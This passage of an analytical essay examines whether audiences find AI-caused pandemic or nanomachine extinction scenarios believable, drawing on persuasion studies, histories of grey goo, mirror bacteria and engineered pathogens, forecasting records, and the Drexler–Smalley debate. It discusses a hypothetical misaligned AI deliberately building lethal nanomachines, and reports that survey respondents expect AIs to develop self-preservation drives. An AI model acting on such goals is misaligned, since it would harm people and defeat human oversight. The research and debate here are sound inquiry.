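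One of the eleven arguments, a control, claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It was among the worst at raising estimates, but people rated it the third most compelling. One participant gave an argument four out of five for being compelling and then cut his estimate from 26% to 0%. This should worry advocates who judge an example by whether listeners call it convincing.

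One of the arguments that raised estimates most was what AI Impacts calls "catastrophic tools". This appears to be the argument in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* that AI would speed up the development of other dangerous technologies and give more people access to them. It raised estimates more than the arguments about AI systems as a rival species or as agents with bad goals. People may therefore find it easier to believe in AI as a source of dangerous inventions than as an enemy, which would make the nanomachine and pandemic stories more believable to an equal degree. With only about 45 people per argument, the order could easily change in another poll.

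News stories can also change people's estimates, even though they contain very little explanation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three experiments run at the University of Zurich with 10,800 American and British participants. Some participants saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short opening text. Others saw headlines about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none.

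The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and 0.25 in another. On a ten-point scale the effect was weaker, and it was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses. They did not ask whether people believed the headlines, but the capability question comes fairly close, since people rated how likely AI was to cause the problem or be able to cause it.

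A headline can't close much inferential distance. If it makes people more willing to believe in the danger, they are probably responding to having come across the idea, or to seeing a newspaper take it seriously. The second response would be reasonable, because people who can't check an argument have to rely partly on who is making it. *AI X-risk in the News*, an analysis of before-and-after surveys, suggests that stories from reputable outlets may raise concern more than other stories do.

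In the largest of the Zurich experiments, people rated existential risks as less likely than present harms such as bias and misinformation, and thought AI less capable of causing them. But they thought both kinds of harm would have about the same impact if they happened, which is strange because existential risks include the end of humanity. Perhaps people rated every impact as high, or didn't stop to imagine an outcome they didn't expect. Hoes and Gilardi varied the type of risk but not how AI would kill people, so their results can't show whether headlines about nanomachines would have worked less well than headlines about disease.

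### Experts who don't know the vocabulary

Many people who build AI systems have not read the arguments about extinction, although they are closer to the subject than any general audience. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in machine learning. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for a leading conference, and about 10% responded. Respondents rated how well they knew various terms and how much they agreed with statements about AI.

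One of the terms was "instrumental convergence", which means the tendency of agents with different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, while 21% knew it fairly well or well. (Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which makes the ignorance sound worse than it was.)

The people who knew the term less well were more likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. Of those less familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 41% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 15% of those who knew that term well or fairly well. Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

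The correlation between familiarity with "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Causation could also run in the other direction, because people who already worry about AI may be more likely to read about it and learn the vocabulary than people who find the idea silly.

AI safety researchers may also account for some of the correlation. They made up 9% of the sample, and most of them came from the fellowship that paid for the survey. Their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.6 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for academics. If they also scored 1.5 standard deviations higher than everyone else on familiarity, which is a guess, they alone would produce a correlation of about −0.18, even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else's opinion.

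About half of the respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts, although most barely knew the term.

Field also ran a small experiment in which he randomly assigned people one of four short texts, so the results did not depend on who chose to read what. The texts were a piece by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on the danger of misaligned AI, a vivid account of the near future, Bill Joy's warning about nanotechnology and other technologies, and an ordinary news article about AI that did not mention extinction. None of them had a clear effect on people's opinions.

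This is weak evidence against the idea that explanation removes doubt. But only 87 people passed this stage, or about 22 per text, and a simple comparison of two groups that small would reliably detect only a very large difference. Yudkowsky would also say that nobody crosses a long inferential distance in a five-minute reading.

Some of the written objections had little to do with missing background. One respondent complained that a text extrapolated naively from a graph, and another that it offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". More explanation would not satisfy these readers without better evidence.

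### Believing it and doing something about it

The worst result for talk of extinction comes from a study of campaign messages. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, three for each of six themes. People saw four messages at a time and picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk came last. Even among people aged 18 to 24, the most receptive group, existential risk came fourth of the six.

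This result may not reflect disbelief, because the survey asked what would make people act, and someone can believe a warning and still not sign anything. They may think that a petition can't stop a superintelligence, or that somebody else is dealing with it. The method also compares the messages only with each other, so those that came last may still have moved people, but less than messages about their jobs did.

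Trippenbach and colleagues propose that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They admit that they inferred these explanations from research on other topics and did not test them.

The idea that people avoid thinking about death fits their own results poorly. Messages about children did very well, and when people in focus groups discussed that theme, they repeatedly brought up teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also did better than messages about existential risk, though they too bring death to mind. A tendency to avoid only the thought of one's own death would not easily explain that second result, because a weapon of mass destruction could kill the people hearing the message.

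Remoteness is a better explanation, since jobs and children are part of everyday life. But it can't be the whole explanation, because inequality and mental health are just as much a part of everyday life, and the messages about them did badly. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the mental health average, which shows how much a theme's score can depend on the wording of three sentences.

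Disbelief may well have contributed, since other polls find that most people think an AI catastrophe is unlikely. Trippenbach and colleagues note that nothing in human experience resembles "being disassembled at a molecular level by swarms of nanomachines". They think *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, changed opinions partly because viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities. By the same reasoning, an audience that remembers COVID-19 should respond better to a pandemic scenario than to one involving nanomachines. This fits the laboratory evidence that people judge what is possible by what has already happened, but the message test did not compare the two scenarios.

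### Rewording the nanomachine story

Without waiting for such a comparison, some advocates have changed the story by introducing the machines later or replacing them with a disease. Others have kept the machines and tried to make them easier to accept.

Yudkowsky and Soares start from biology, with algae and ribosomes, and only then ask listeners to imagine improved versions. This approach uses what listeners learned at school and gives them a precedent, which is something that helped to persuade children in the experiments on possibility.

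The comparison does little to support the premise that an AI could design the machines with few experiments. A listener who believes the whole story may have accepted the rest of it because one part was familiar.

Yudkowsky changed "diamondoid" to "covalently bonded" bacteria for people who argue about how to assemble diamond, and they already know some chemistry. The new name doesn't help ordinary listeners, who now have to ask what a covalent bond is, and the answer won't tell them what is special about these bacteria.

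titotal, who wrote the essay *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* under that name, objects that people can't check invented terms. Someone who looks up "diamondoid bacteria" in the scientific literature finds no research on it. If he looks up "diamondoid" alone, he finds a class of small hydrocarbon molecules. He might reasonably conclude that the speaker made the whole thing up, although people have published designs and criticisms under other names. An established term such as "molecular nanotechnology" sounds no less like science fiction, but it leads to Drexler's work and to his critics. For a listener who wants to fill in the missing steps himself, an invented term makes the distance longer.

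None of these attempts included a test of whether it worked. Advocates know which versions led to arguments, but have only impressions of which were well received.

### The missing experiment

Searches of the web and of recent preprints found no experiment that directly tests whether audiences find an AI-caused pandemic more believable than an AI attack with nanomachines. Such an experiment would tell randomly chosen groups of people the same story about a misaligned AI, changing only how it kills people. One group would read that the AI uses nanomachines, another that it uses a pandemic, and a third would read nothing about the method. All participants would then estimate how likely AI is to kill everyone. Without such a test, the claim that audiences find the pandemic more believable still rests on advocates' impressions and on experiments about other subjects.

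Without the group that reads about no method, nobody could tell whether the pandemic helps the argument or the nanomachines harm it. Suppose people who read about nanomachines gave a lower chance of extinction by *any* means than people who read about no method. They might be reasoning that if this is the best example the speaker can think of, his case must be weak. Without some such reason, the lower estimate would be a mistake, since an AI that can't build nanomachines may still have other ways to kill people.

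With more groups, researchers could separate the effect of familiarity from that of missing background. One group could read about the same machines under a plain name such as "artificial algae", without any new facts. If that group believed the story more, the old name must have been part of the problem. Another could read a full account of how the machines would work, including what critics say about them. The researchers would also need to ask separate questions about whether the mechanism is possible, whether an AI could produce it soon, and whether it would leave any survivors.

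The researchers would need about 390 people in each group, or roughly 2,000 for all five, to reliably detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two groups. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 4,800 for one of their experiments on headlines.

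## Historical cases: exotic dangers that were dismissed, accepted or withdrawn

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the article in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. He worried that engineered organisms and nanomachines might copy themselves, so a single release could spread like a flu epidemic and nobody could call it back. Official bodies later came to regard runaway nanomachines as too remote a danger to matter, while governments wrote rules for research that makes pathogens more dangerous.

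### Grey goo

Grey goo is the scenario in which self-replicating nanomachines consume the biosphere. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler asked readers to imagine a machine in a bottle of chemicals, copying itself every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, 36 doublings would have turned one machine into more than 68 billion. In less than two days the copies would outweigh the Earth, if the chemicals lasted. The arithmetic is correct, but it is no evidence that anyone could build the first machine. More than a hundred pages later, Drexler described tough, omnivorous "bacteria" that might blow about like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days.

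Fries (2018), in *Nanotechnology and the Gray Goo Scenario*, notes that Drexler gave gray goo only two pages and used it as an argument for foresight. Much later, in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) explained that he had feared people would be so taken with the benefits of nanotechnology, such as curing cancer, that they would ignore the dangers.

Novelists took up the idea quickly. Stanley Schmidt, who edited the magazine *Analog Science Fiction and Fact*, told his writers to read Drexler's book and write about it. Drexler later recalled that people soon saw advanced nanotechnology through fiction. In 1985, Greg Bear had already published *Blood Music*, a novel in which altered human cells transform the world. A listener who says that grey goo comes from science fiction is therefore partly right, although the early stories did not clearly distinguish nanomachines from engineered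 life.

Joy traced his unease to meeting the inventor Ray Kurzweil at a conference in autumn 1998; no new experiment prompted his essay. He wanted scientists to give up research on self-replicating technologies. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that the technologies were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were a better answer. Both men took the danger seriously but disagreed about the remedy. Joy's professional standing probably drew more attention to the idea than any discovery had, since Drexler had published a similar warning 14 years earlier.

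In Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), swarms of nanorobots escape from a laboratory in the Nevada desert. The book spent 15 weeks on the *New York Times* bestseller list. Crichton added a five-page bibliography and a preface warning that people would someday release self-replicating entities into the environment. Prince Charles and others worried about grey goo, and some campaigners wanted a moratorium on nanotechnology. In 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study the field's benefits and risks.

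There is little sign that the wider public panicked. Cobb and Macoubrie's 2004 survey found Americans more hopeful than worried about nanotechnology. The alarm may have been mostly among campaigners, journalists and officials, and among scientists who feared a public panic.

By then "nanotechnology" also had another meaning. President Bill Clinton had made it a priority for federal research, and the official definition covered almost any work on structures between 1 and 100 billionths of a metre across. Most researchers who now used the word were improving sun creams, plastics and computer chips. They had no connection to Drexler's machines, and they had funding to protect.

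In August 2004, a physicist wrote in Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* that many scientists thought Drexler's robots "so self-evidently absurd as not to be worth considering". Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who debated Drexler, and other leading scientists publicly ridiculed the idea, according to the blog post *New book on Nanoscale Science and Technology*. At a workshop for the British study of nanotechnology, many participants thought that self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible, according to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003). Some of the experts there worried more that nanotubes and other tiny particles might harm people's health. The academies' final report, published in July 2004, also concentrated on particles and discussed grey goo only in an annex.

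The physicist in Physics World explained that pictures of tiny submarines in the bloodstream look absurd to a scientist because they assume that everyday engineering still works when shrunk. At the nanoscale, molecules constantly knock a machine about and surfaces stick together. His sense of absurdity rested on knowledge that most people who laugh at nanorobots lack, and he concluded only that Drexler's approach was the least likely to succeed, not that it was "physically impossible".

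Other dismissals were weaker. *It's a Smaller World*, a Project Syndicate commentary from the same period, called grey goo "a purely imaginary danger" because nobody knew how to build the machines. That was a good reason not to expect them soon. The commentary added that the machines would have the same limits as bacteria, which can't travel far without being carried and run out of raw material. But it also pointed out that bacteria took over the world billions of years ago and kill people who are careless with them. Sharing the limits of bacteria is therefore weak evidence that the machines would be safe.

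Drexler thinks professional interest distorted the science. He says researchers who wanted to separate their own fields from grey goo ended up making "false scientific denials" of his original ideas. Drexler had an interest of his own, since he had founded the Foresight Institute, which promoted his vision of nanotechnology, and fear of grey goo was bad for that vision too.

In June 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix published the paper *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, which argued that a factory with molecule-sized parts doesn't need machines that roam about copying themselves, and would be simpler and more efficient without them. Nobody would therefore have a reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator requires. The publisher's press release was titled "Nanotechnology Pioneer Slays Grey Goo Myths". The *Sydney Morning Herald* reported that Drexler now saw "nothing to fear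 from nanotechnology" and, two sentences later, that he considered non-replicating weapons a far more serious danger.

Drexler still said that physical law allowed grey goo, though many readers must have concluded that it was impossible. He and Phoenix had withdrawn the claim that manufacturers would need dangerous replicators and might lose control of them by accident. That is a weak reason to reject Yudkowsky's story, in which an AI makes the machines on purpose. An AI trying to replace human industry, or to kill people, might have the incentive that Drexler and Phoenix said was missing.

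Drexler also regretted the name. He thought that "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" would have attracted less attention, and that he should have described molecular manufacturing from the start as a desktop machine with a fan and small rubber feet. He may be right, but these were guesses that he never tested on an audience.

### Engineered pathogens

Engineered disease was also a theme of popular fiction. Crichton became famous in 1969 with *The Andromeda Strain*, about a lethal microbe from space, and in Stephen King's *The Stand* (1978) a man-made flu kills almost everyone. These books did not make engineered pandemics seem ridiculous, so a background in science fiction is not enough to discredit a danger.

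The first scientists to worry about recombinant DNA research were people who could already do the experiments. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked other researchers to postpone some kinds of this research. In February 1975 some 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could continue under precautions matched to the estimated risk, but that researchers should put off the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for the research it funded. It began to relax them within a few years, as the work went on without the feared accidents.

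Officials listened to the biologists before any engineered organism had caused an epidemic. The biologists were more credible than campaigners would have been because they stood to lose time and freedom if others believed their warning. But they also hoped that regulating themselves would prevent stricter laws.

Asilomar was about accidents. Officials came to accept the danger of deliberate attacks separately, because governments had built biological weapons themselves. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, and an international treaty banning such weapons opened for signature in 1972. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that the Soviet Union had kept a programme going despite the treaty.

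Fiction also helped. In 1998, according to press reports, Clinton read *The Cobra Event*, Richard Preston's novel about a terrorist with an engineered virus, and was alarmed enough to ask officials how realistic it was. They could answer by describing the Soviet programme. Four years later, *Prey* raised the same question about nanorobots, but experts had no comparable programme to cite. Both novels drew attention to a danger, but what happened next depended on the evidence experts could show.

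Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. The work caused a public dispute in 2011 and 2012. H5N1 rarely infected humans, but more than half of the people with confirmed infections had died. In December 2011 an American biosecurity advisory board recommended that journals leave out the details of the teams' methods. Flu researchers then voluntarily paused such work, and the pause lasted about a year.

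In March 2012 the board reversed its advice after seeing revised papers and hearing more about the results. Both papers appeared in full that year, and the American government issued a policy for overseeing research with similar dangers. Two laboratories had already made a pathogen more transmissible, so specialists did not dispute that it could be done. They disagreed sharply about whether the benefits justified the risk and how deadly the altered viruses would be in people.

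COVID-19 gave the general public a precedent for a dangerous new disease. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, directly or indirectly, or roughly 0.2% of the world's population. The pandemic is good evidence that a new disease can reach every country before governments stop it, but very weak evidence that one could leave no survivors.

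Specialists took engineered pandemics seriously before COVID-19. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote *The Precipice* before the outbreak and published it in March 2020. He put the chance that an engineered pandemic would destroy humanity's long-term potential within a century at about one in 30, compared with one in 10,000 for a natural pandemic. COVID-19 may have changed public opinion much more than specialist opinion, but the polls from 2023 and 2024 include no earlier figure for comparison.

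The argument over where COVID-19 came from shows the risk of reading too much into an idea's respectability. Whichever explanation is right, a laboratory origin became much more acceptable to discuss without becoming correspondingly better established. In February 2020 a group of scientists condemned, in *The Lancet*, "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin. In May 2021 eighteen scientists wrote in *Science* that investigators should take an accidental laboratory release seriously, and President Joe Biden ordered an intelligence review the same month. No decisive evidence had appeared in between. An organiser of the first letter led a nonprofit that had funded research at the Wuhan laboratory under suspicion, but *The Lancet* did not fully disclose this until 2021.

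### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024 the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. They warned about mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and all known life uses the same set. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite set. Nobody has made one, and the scientists thought doing so would take at least a decade.

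They argued that living things recognise and attack microbes largely by molecular shape. Immune systems might therefore fail to respond properly to a mirror bacterium, and the organisms that normally keep bacteria in check might be unable to infect or digest it. If it could also find enough to live on, it might spread through the environment and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. The scientists recommended against trying to create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe.

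This threat must sound at least as strange as grey goo to most people. It is artificial, copies itself, has no natural enemies and might damage much of the biosphere. Understanding it also requires learning several things, beginning with the handedness of molecules. Yet biologists and science journalists discussed it seriously, and few specialists ridiculed it.

One reason may be who gave the warning. Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell and abandoned the goal, and her co-authors included Nobel laureates and experts on immunity, ecology and plant disease. The conclusion was more likely to hurt their careers than help them. Like Berg's group, they were asking people in their own field to stop. The length of the technical report also mattered, because specialists could look up the step they doubted and dispute it.

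Ordinary bacteria are also a close precedent for mirror bacteria. A mirror bacterium would be a reflected copy of something that already works, whereas the machines Drexler imagined would need new parts and a new way to assemble them. This certainly makes mirror bacteria more familiar and may also make them more plausible, so the case doesn't show whether familiarity or plausibility led people to take the danger seriously. It does show that an audience can take an exotic danger seriously when it already has most of the background.

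Some researchers disagree with the warning, arguing that a mirror organism might starve because most food has the wrong handedness for it, that immune systems might cope better than feared, and that the prospect is too distant to justify restrictions now. Chemists who make mirror-image molecules worry about losing useful research, because the body breaks these molecules down slowly, which could make them good medicines. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, has argued for keeping that work separate from the creation of mirror organisms.

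In February 2025 scientists discussed mirror life at a meeting in Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. In 2026 mirror bacteria are still hypothetical, and by one published estimate they should remain so for years. The harder practical question is how far researchers may go towards making one, since the components of a mirror cell have other uses. Critics of the nanomachine story have seldom asked where research should stop.

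### Three cases are a small sample

These cases show that people don't always laugh off exotic self-replicating threats, but they can't show how often people do. The cases aren't a random sample. Grey goo and Asilomar are both famous, and exotic warnings that nobody noticed would be harder to find and might look quite different.

The cases also differ in several ways. Mirror bacteria had expert advocates, a close natural precedent, a detailed report and an audience with the right training. Grey goo had fewer of these advantages and a sillier name. Any of these differences could explain why the two were received differently, and three cases are too few to show how much each contributed. The difference in audience makes the comparison especially misleading, since biologists heard about mirror bacteria from other biologists, while many people first heard about grey goo from a novel.

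Nobody knows yet which of the reactions were right, either. No one has built a free-living nanomachine or a mirror bacterium, and no engineered pandemic has killed a large share of humanity. Scientists may have been right to reject grey goo, or they may have rejected it too soon. Predictions whose outcome is known are a better test of how far a feeling of absurdity can be trusted.

### How often strange predictions come true

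Advocates like to mention experts who dismissed flight or space travel. A commenter on *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* recalled the astronomer Carl Sagan's answer that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, but also at Bozo the Clown. Hardly anyone retells the dismissal of an idea that failed, because it makes a duller story than the dismissal of one that later worked.

Suppose that people made 1,000 absurd-sounding predictions a century ago and 50 came true. If we remember 60% of the successes but only 2% of the failures, we remember 30 successes and 19 failures. About 61% of the predictions we remember came true, compared with 5% of all the predictions. The numbers are invented, but the difference matters because calling predictions absurd does worse than saying we don't know only when more than 15% of them come true.

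Researchers can avoid part of this problem by scoring a complete list of predictions. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate these predictions for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*. The five-point scale ran from "Bingo", for a remarkable prediction that had come true, through "Not Yet" to "What?", as in "What were they thinking?". A forecast passed if its average rating was 2 or better.

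About 45 of the 100 passed, compared with about 80% of those in computing and communications. The experts gave some of the best ratings to the widespread use of computers in business and to satellite broadcasts into people's homes, and some of the worst to human hibernation and to the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

Predictions by science-fiction writers are a closer match to the nanomachine story. Holden Karnofsky, who was helping to run a large charitable funder at the time, asked the research company Arb to examine the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky writes in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he wanted people who had thought about technology but were not famous for being right. Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three writers' non-fiction, and extracted every prediction it could find. The scorers judged whether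 each prediction had come true and rated its difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a prediction that followed no existing trend.

The table gives the writers' results for predictions rated 4 or 5 that looked at least 30 years ahead, and leaves out those too ambiguous to score.

| Predictions | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov, difficult predictions | 10 | 11 | 48% |
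| Clarke, difficult predictions | 14 | 10 | 58% |
| Heinlein, difficult predictions | 1 | 16 | 6% |
| Kahn and Wiener, 100 "very likely" innovations | about 45 | about 55 | 45% |

Three of the four rates are far above 15%. Someone who had given each of Asimov's or Clarke's difficult predictions a 1% chance would have done much worse than someone who answered 50% every time. Heinlein's rate is below 15%, so dismissing his predictions would have been better. But with only 17 predictions, a writer whose true rate was 15% would do this badly about a quarter of the time. Together, the three writers got 25 of 62 predictions right, or 40%. The rate falls to 34% if the 12 ambiguous predictions are counted as wrong.

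This gives only limited support to Yudkowsky's claim that calling things absurd has done worse than admitting ignorance, because a difficult prediction need not sound absurd. In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, which is impressive because it is restrained. Karnofsky notes that many of Clarke's correct predictions similarly amount to saying that progress won't be too exciting. The scorers also had to guess decades later how surprising each prediction had been at the time. None of these studies asked people in 1964 or 1967 which predictions sounded absurd, and without that information nobody can calculate how often absurd-sounding predictions came true.

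Accuracy scores for bolder futurists vary widely depending on who does the scoring. Kurzweil has claimed that 86% of his predictions were right. A sceptical blogger graded a list of predictions that Kurzweil's admirers cite and found 7% correct, and gave two other well-known futurists 3% and 10%. Karnofsky describes an assessment of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2019 that found almost three times as many false as true. That implies that about a quarter were right, for a forecaster whom many people considered absurd.

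Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, tested more directly whether it is safer to expect things to stay the same, by comparing predictions by Americans with what had happened since. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so, and predictions that things would stay the same were not significantly more accurate than predictions of change. Wise also found that experts in a technology predicted its future no better than other people did. This weakens the case for trusting a chemist who finds a prediction about chemistry in fifty years absurd, though not for trusting the chemist's judgment of what is possible today. Predictions about the effects of technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, and every story about how an AI might kill everyone includes both kinds.

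The enthusiasts were overconfident, even though many of their forecasts came true. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, notes that Kahn and Wiener apparently expected 90 to 95% of their list to come true, but 45% did. On the logarithmic score, where numbers closer to zero are better, a forecaster who gave each item 92.5% would have averaged about −1.46. A sceptic who gave each item 1% would have averaged −2.08, and someone who gave each item 50% would have averaged −0.69. A forecaster who knew that 45% would come true, but not which ones, would have scored only slightly better than −0.69.

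## Technical evidence: how different the two mechanisms are in plausibility

To judge whether a particular machine would work or a particular disease would spread, we need the work of chemists, biologists and security researchers who have studied the two mechanisms, or parts of them, because we can't determine this from forecasters' track records. We can ask three questions about each mechanism: whether it is physically possible, whether an AI could bring it about soon, and whether it would kill everyone.

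The first question is easy to answer for pandemics, because pathogens exist, epidemics have killed most of some populations, and laboratories have already made some viruses more dangerous. People have been arguing for forty years about the answer for nanomachines.

### What algae prove

In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares start from living things. They point out that algae are about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, run on sunlight and copy themselves, typically in 10 to 20 hours. Ribosomes inside them follow coded instructions to build proteins, which can make non-protein materials such as wood and bone. Some proteins look like machine parts. One, kinesin, carries cargo along fibres inside cells, taking up to 200 steps a second.

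Algae show that microscopic machines can copy themselves. But the machines in the story are also as strong as diamond, carry out an AI's instructions and kill on cue, and algae have none of these properties.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that biology is only a lower bound on what is possible, because evolution has to proceed by small changes, each useful at the time. A giraffe's brain sends signals to its throat through a nerve that runs down the neck and back up again, about 15 feet in total. The route made sense in fish, which have no necks, and evolution never rerouted it. Evolution also relies mostly on proteins, because a slightly altered protein often still works, even though the forces that hold a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond.

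Their most detailed example is an artificial red blood cell, a microscopic pressure tank of diamond or sapphire-like material that the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas designed on paper in 1998. Freitas calculated that it could safely hold gas at 1,000 atmospheres and deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural cells. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this exact design might well fail and that building one is "another matter entirely", but they use it to show how far biology is from the physical limits.

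The argument is convincing about strength and speed, but less so about replication. Freitas's tank doesn't reproduce, and neither do aircraft, which carry far heavier loads than birds but come from factories. Algae show that a tiny machine can copy itself, and diamond is much stronger than protein, but neither fact shows that a tiny machine can build copies of itself from diamond.

The two properties may be hard to combine. A commenter in an online debate about the nanomachine scenario explained that stiff materials are supposed to let a machine place every part exactly. Without them, the machine works more like a cell, in which parts drift about, steps often fail, and a lot of other machinery is needed for repairs and recycling. The evidence is therefore strongest for nanomachines that closely resemble living cells. But a deadly machine of that kind would be more or less an engineered microbe,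 so the scenario would hardly differ from the pandemic one.

### Fingers, enzymes and water

In 2001 Richard Smalley, the Nobel laureate who publicly ridiculed Drexler's robots, wrote that "self-replicating, mechanical nanobots are simply not possible in our world". He argued that a machine that builds things atom by atom would need several fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that these fingers, made of atoms themselves, would be too fat to fit in the space and too sticky to let go. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, which quotes his remark, answers that these are objections to mechanosynthesis (forming chemical bonds by mechanically positioning reactive molecules), not to self-replication.

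*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced four letters in which the two men argued about this. Drexler complained that Smalley was attacking a machine nobody had proposed. He said his own machines would bring whole molecules together and let them react, and like enzymes and ribosomes, they would need no fingers.

Smalley responded to the comparison by arguing that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, so a machine that relied on them could not make anything unstable in water. He wrote that this ruled out steel, silicon crystals and most of the other materials that modern technology depends on. If Drexler meant a machine that did equally precise chemistry without water, Smalley argued, he was relying on a kind of chemistry that "has eluded us for centuries".

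Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes or living cells. Conveyors would carry molecules to devices that held them in position, and keeping the wrong molecules apart would prevent most unwanted reactions. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, engineers could change the conditions or make something else. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together will produce a reaction, but usually not the one you want. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

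Their letters could not settle how long that list was. Drexler wrote to the same magazine in 2004 that some scientists endorsed Smalley's conclusions but none had been willing to endorse his argument that controlled chemistry needs water, according to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*. This is weak evidence against that argument, since most chemists had no reason to reply. But Smalley had not shown that the machines were impossible. Even if he was right about water, an AI could still try to build something dangerous out of what he called "the meat and bone of biology".

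The US Congress requested a review of federal nanotechnology research, which led to the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006). According to Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that looked into the subject in the mid-2010s, the review committee identified no specific flaws in Drexler's calculations but thought that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rates or range of products of such manufacturing systems. The Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* quotes the committee's remark that experiments to support such predictions did not appear to exist. The committee recommended conducting such experiments.

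The British academies had been more dismissive in 2004, writing that they had seen no evidence in the scientific literature that such machines were possible. Open Philanthropy points out that the academies' report covered the matter in only two pages and cited little beyond the letters between Drexler and Smalley, a paper by Drexler and Phoenix, and one chemist's opinion.

The funder also interviewed five specialists, including Drexler and Phoenix, who generally thought some form of atomically precise manufacturing could work in principle. Two of the others doubted important parts of it. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, thought it would work only with a limited range of materials. Richard Jones, a physicist at Sheffield, doubted that soft, protein-like machines could be used to build hard ones, which is how the AI gets from proteins to diamond in Yudkowsky's story.

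### Putting down two carbon atoms

In the early 2000s, Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration, a project to build what Drexler had described. They planned to form bonds on diamond mechanically, then assemble complex structures, then do this on a large scale, and finally build a factory that could make almost anything, including another factory. They expected to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial factories by 2030.

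The first task was to put two carbon atoms on a diamond surface and leave them there. Mann and colleagues, who worked on the project, simulated a tool that would carry the pair on its tip. The carbon bonded readily to the surface when the tool was lowered, but it also stayed attached to the tool. When the tool pulled away, tearing the carbon off the surface took less energy than releasing it from the tool. With a tip containing germanium, the simulated placement failed four times out of five, and with silicon it failed every time.

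A later paper claimed that the germanium tool worked every time in a better simulation. A computational physicist who reviewed the project found this hard to believe, but admitted he didn't know enough about the method to judge. The first calculations had also predicted that two tools could fuse if they met, and that a tool would be useless once it had picked up stray hydrogen.

One of Drexler's designs, a tiny gear, contains about 3,500 atoms. A machine that built it two atoms at a time would need about 1,750 placements. To have an even chance of finishing without a mistake, it could fail only about once in 2,500 placements. A machine that could detect and correct its mistakes could fail more often, but it would have to be able to remove atoms as well as add them.

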